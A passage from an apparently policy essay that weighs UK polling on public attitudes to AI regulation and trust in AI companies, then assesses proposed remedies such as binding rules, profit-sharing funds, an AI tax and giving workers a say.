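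### What does the public want?

The public wants compulsory rules. Diffusion's *UK Compass* surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, and the Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 adults at about the same time.

| Survey | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Companies should not roll out AI until it is "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down" | 89% agree |
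| Ada Lovelace Institute | Some uses should face limits or bans on ethical or social grounds, even if they bring economic benefit | Almost three-quarters agree |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Keeping pace with other countries matters, "even if this means lighter rules" | 38% agree |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Mandatory safety testing | 82% support |
| Diffusion | The UK needs stronger laws to make AI safe and secure | 85% |
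| Diffusion | Prefer to rely on voluntary industry guidelines | 10% |
| Diffusion | Pace of AI development | 65% "too fast", 2% too slow |

The 89% figure is probably inflated, because polls like this tend to overstate agreement and few people would back the release of products that nobody had proved safe. But if respondents had agreed with everything, much more than 38% would have agreed with the statement about keeping up with other countries.

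Diffusion's 85% has a different weakness. If respondents could choose only between stronger laws and voluntary guidelines, someone who thinks the existing laws are fine but poorly enforced had no good answer. Sampling error hardly matters with majorities this large. Diffusion reports a margin of error of 2.7 points, about what 1,300 equally weighted answers would give. The margin is that wide partly because Diffusion deliberately interviewed extra people from some ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies.

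*Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) also reports strong support for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining in the King's College London survey on AI and work. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's Institute for AI, told DIGIT that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better (Greenberg, *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). Her claim is hard to reconcile with the 65% who think AI is developing too fast, or with the 89% who would accept delays for safety.

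Support for caution depends on the subject. Diffusion asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity in six areas. On four of the questions, including copyright and children's safety, the protective side won by between three to one and seven to one. But opinion on digital ID was almost evenly split, and the two sides were only seven points apart on sharing NHS patient data with technology companies. The paper's summary claims that people picked safety every time.

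The Tony Blair Institute also proposes digital ID as a remedy, because it would make it easier to check who is real online. Burnham scrapped the government's scheme in his first week, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026).

The people who want laws have little faith in the government that would write them. In Diffusion's survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. This may be why 89% in the same poll said independent regulation was important. A regulator that ministers can't easily overrule would fit these answers better than a new team in the prime minister's office.

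### Do people trust AI companies?

Most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI companies, but they dislike tobacco and gambling companies far more, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* from autumn 2026. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five are not fans of the big AI companies.

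Tobacco and gambling are among the most tightly regulated consumer industries in the UK and still among the least popular, so regulation doesn't necessarily make people like an industry. It may not need to, because people can rely on a product without liking the company that makes it. Patients who think drug companies are greedy still take antibiotics, partly because a regulator has checked the drugs.

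Some people would not be satisfied by any rule. Nearly half of Britons would make generative AI disappear if they could, according to TechRadar's *It's not just you*. In the youngest age group, about twice as many would get rid of it as would keep it. Many of these young people presumably used a chatbot in the week they were polled, and they could choose to get rid of AI in a poll without having to give anything up.

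### Would any of the remedies work?

One option is to pass binding rules on AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up 10 points in about two years. They could be wrong about how they would feel. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, yet the Tony Blair Institute lists France and Germany among the countries where trust in AI is low. This is only weak evidence that regulation doesn't build trust, since much of the Act applies only later and many people may not have heard of it.

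The best experimental evidence on safeguards comes from the UK government tracker of August 2023, which tested people's choices about imaginary AI systems. The researchers concluded that clear and effective safeguards can reduce how much risks put people off AI. But a system's risk had the same influence on people's choices whether or not they read about a safeguard, so any effect was probably modest. Safeguards may also be harder to trust in a real setting, such as a hospital, than in a survey.

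**More experience of AI.** People who use AI or feel confident with it tend to like it more, but as the Tony Blair Institute accepts, this doesn't show that using it changed their minds. In Diffusion's survey, 31% of people who had used AI were excited about its future, compared with 11% of those who hadn't. However, 63% of graduates were concerned about AI, not far below the 72% of non-graduates.

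**Better public services.** The Tony Blair Institute gives no evidence that a useful AI tool in one public service makes people trust AI in others. It notes that trust is much higher in India (76%), Nigeria (79%) and China (68%) than in the UK, and that AI has come to stand for growth and progress in those countries. But they differ from the UK in many ways besides how they talk about AI. For example, a young worker in a fast-growing economy may have better reason to expect new technology to bring her a better job.

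**Hopeful messages.** Diffusion had people rate five political messages second by second as they heard them. Messages that offered a positive vision, but named nobody responsible and had no concrete plan, did well at first, but their ratings collapsed when people thought them over. The most persuasive messages named who was responsible, what was at stake and what to do about it. The test didn't measure whether people went on to trust AI more, but it suggests that sounding confident may not be enough for ministers.

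**A share of the gains.** IPPR has identified a widespread belief that AI will mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. In Diffusion's survey, 68% thought so, and King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* gives a similar figure of 65%. No evidence shows that a fund to share the gains would change this belief, and the fund's size would matter a great deal.

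The UK already has a Sovereign AI Fund, through which the state invests in AI companies. Powell and Jung want some of the profits to go to the public, as dividends or as support for people whose jobs are most at risk. Imagine that the state invests £500 million and its shares rise in value to £2.5 billion. Divided among roughly 55 million UK adults, the £2 billion profit would come to about £36 each, which few would notice. Divided among 100,000 people who had lost their jobs to AI, it would come to £20,000 each. (The investment, the profit and the number of job losses are invented.)

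A fund that owns shares only in British start-ups would also miss profits that go to American companies. A tax on work done by AI would avoid this problem, because the government could collect it wherever a UK business uses AI, whoever built the model. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* found that 55–58% of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters supported such a tax. Conservative voters favoured it by 38% to 27%, and Reform UK voters were split. But the tax would make AI more expensive to use, which conflicts with the G7 target.

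**A say at work.** Powell and Jung write that giving workers a meaningful say in how their employer uses AI can reduce anxiety. They cite two studies, one still unpublished at the time. The idea deserves a proper trial because it costs little and could deal with all three of the call-centre operator's possible objections. She could show managers where the system goes wrong, ask who sees the callers' details, and bargain over the savings.

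Devlin's remedy, giving people a choice about using AI, is the hardest to judge by its results. An easy way to opt out might reassure people enough to try AI, or it might lead more of them to opt out. If people have a right to refuse AI, that right doesn't depend on which of these happens, but a government seeking faster adoption will want to know which is more likely.

The CBI's voluntary code might help companies that don't know where to start. But it looks like a weak way to reassure the public, since only one person in ten prefers voluntary guidelines to stronger laws.

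The NHS could test some of these ideas fairly cheaply. Suppose 90 GP surgeries are about to start using AI to take notes, and researchers randomly divide them into three groups. The first group gives patients the usual notice. The second adds that an independent body has tested the tool, and the third adds a box to tick for "no AI". More patients would probably refuse in the third group simply because refusing is easy, so the researchers should also ask patients in all three groups, before and after, how much they trust the tool.

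### Who gains from faster adoption?

Several of these bodies have an interest in the answer. techUK's members sell AI, and techUK is helping to deliver parts of the June package that it analysed. The CBI's members hope to profit from using AI, and Oliver Wyman advises companies on the kind of project its report recommends. The Tony Blair Institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which runs data centres for AI. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but all four bodies describe slow adoption as the main danger.

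IPPR and the Ada Lovelace Institute don't sell AI, but IPPR has long supported redistribution and the Ada Lovelace Institute has long supported regulation. Each found that the public's worries call for the remedy it already favoured. Devlin and Jack Stilgoe help run RAi UK, whose work would matter less if the public weren't worried about AI.

The government has the most mixed interests. It has promised faster adoption, it buys AI for public services, and it would write any new rules. A minister who delayed a popular hospital tool for another six months of testing would be doing what 89% of the public say they want, but would make the G7 target harder to reach.
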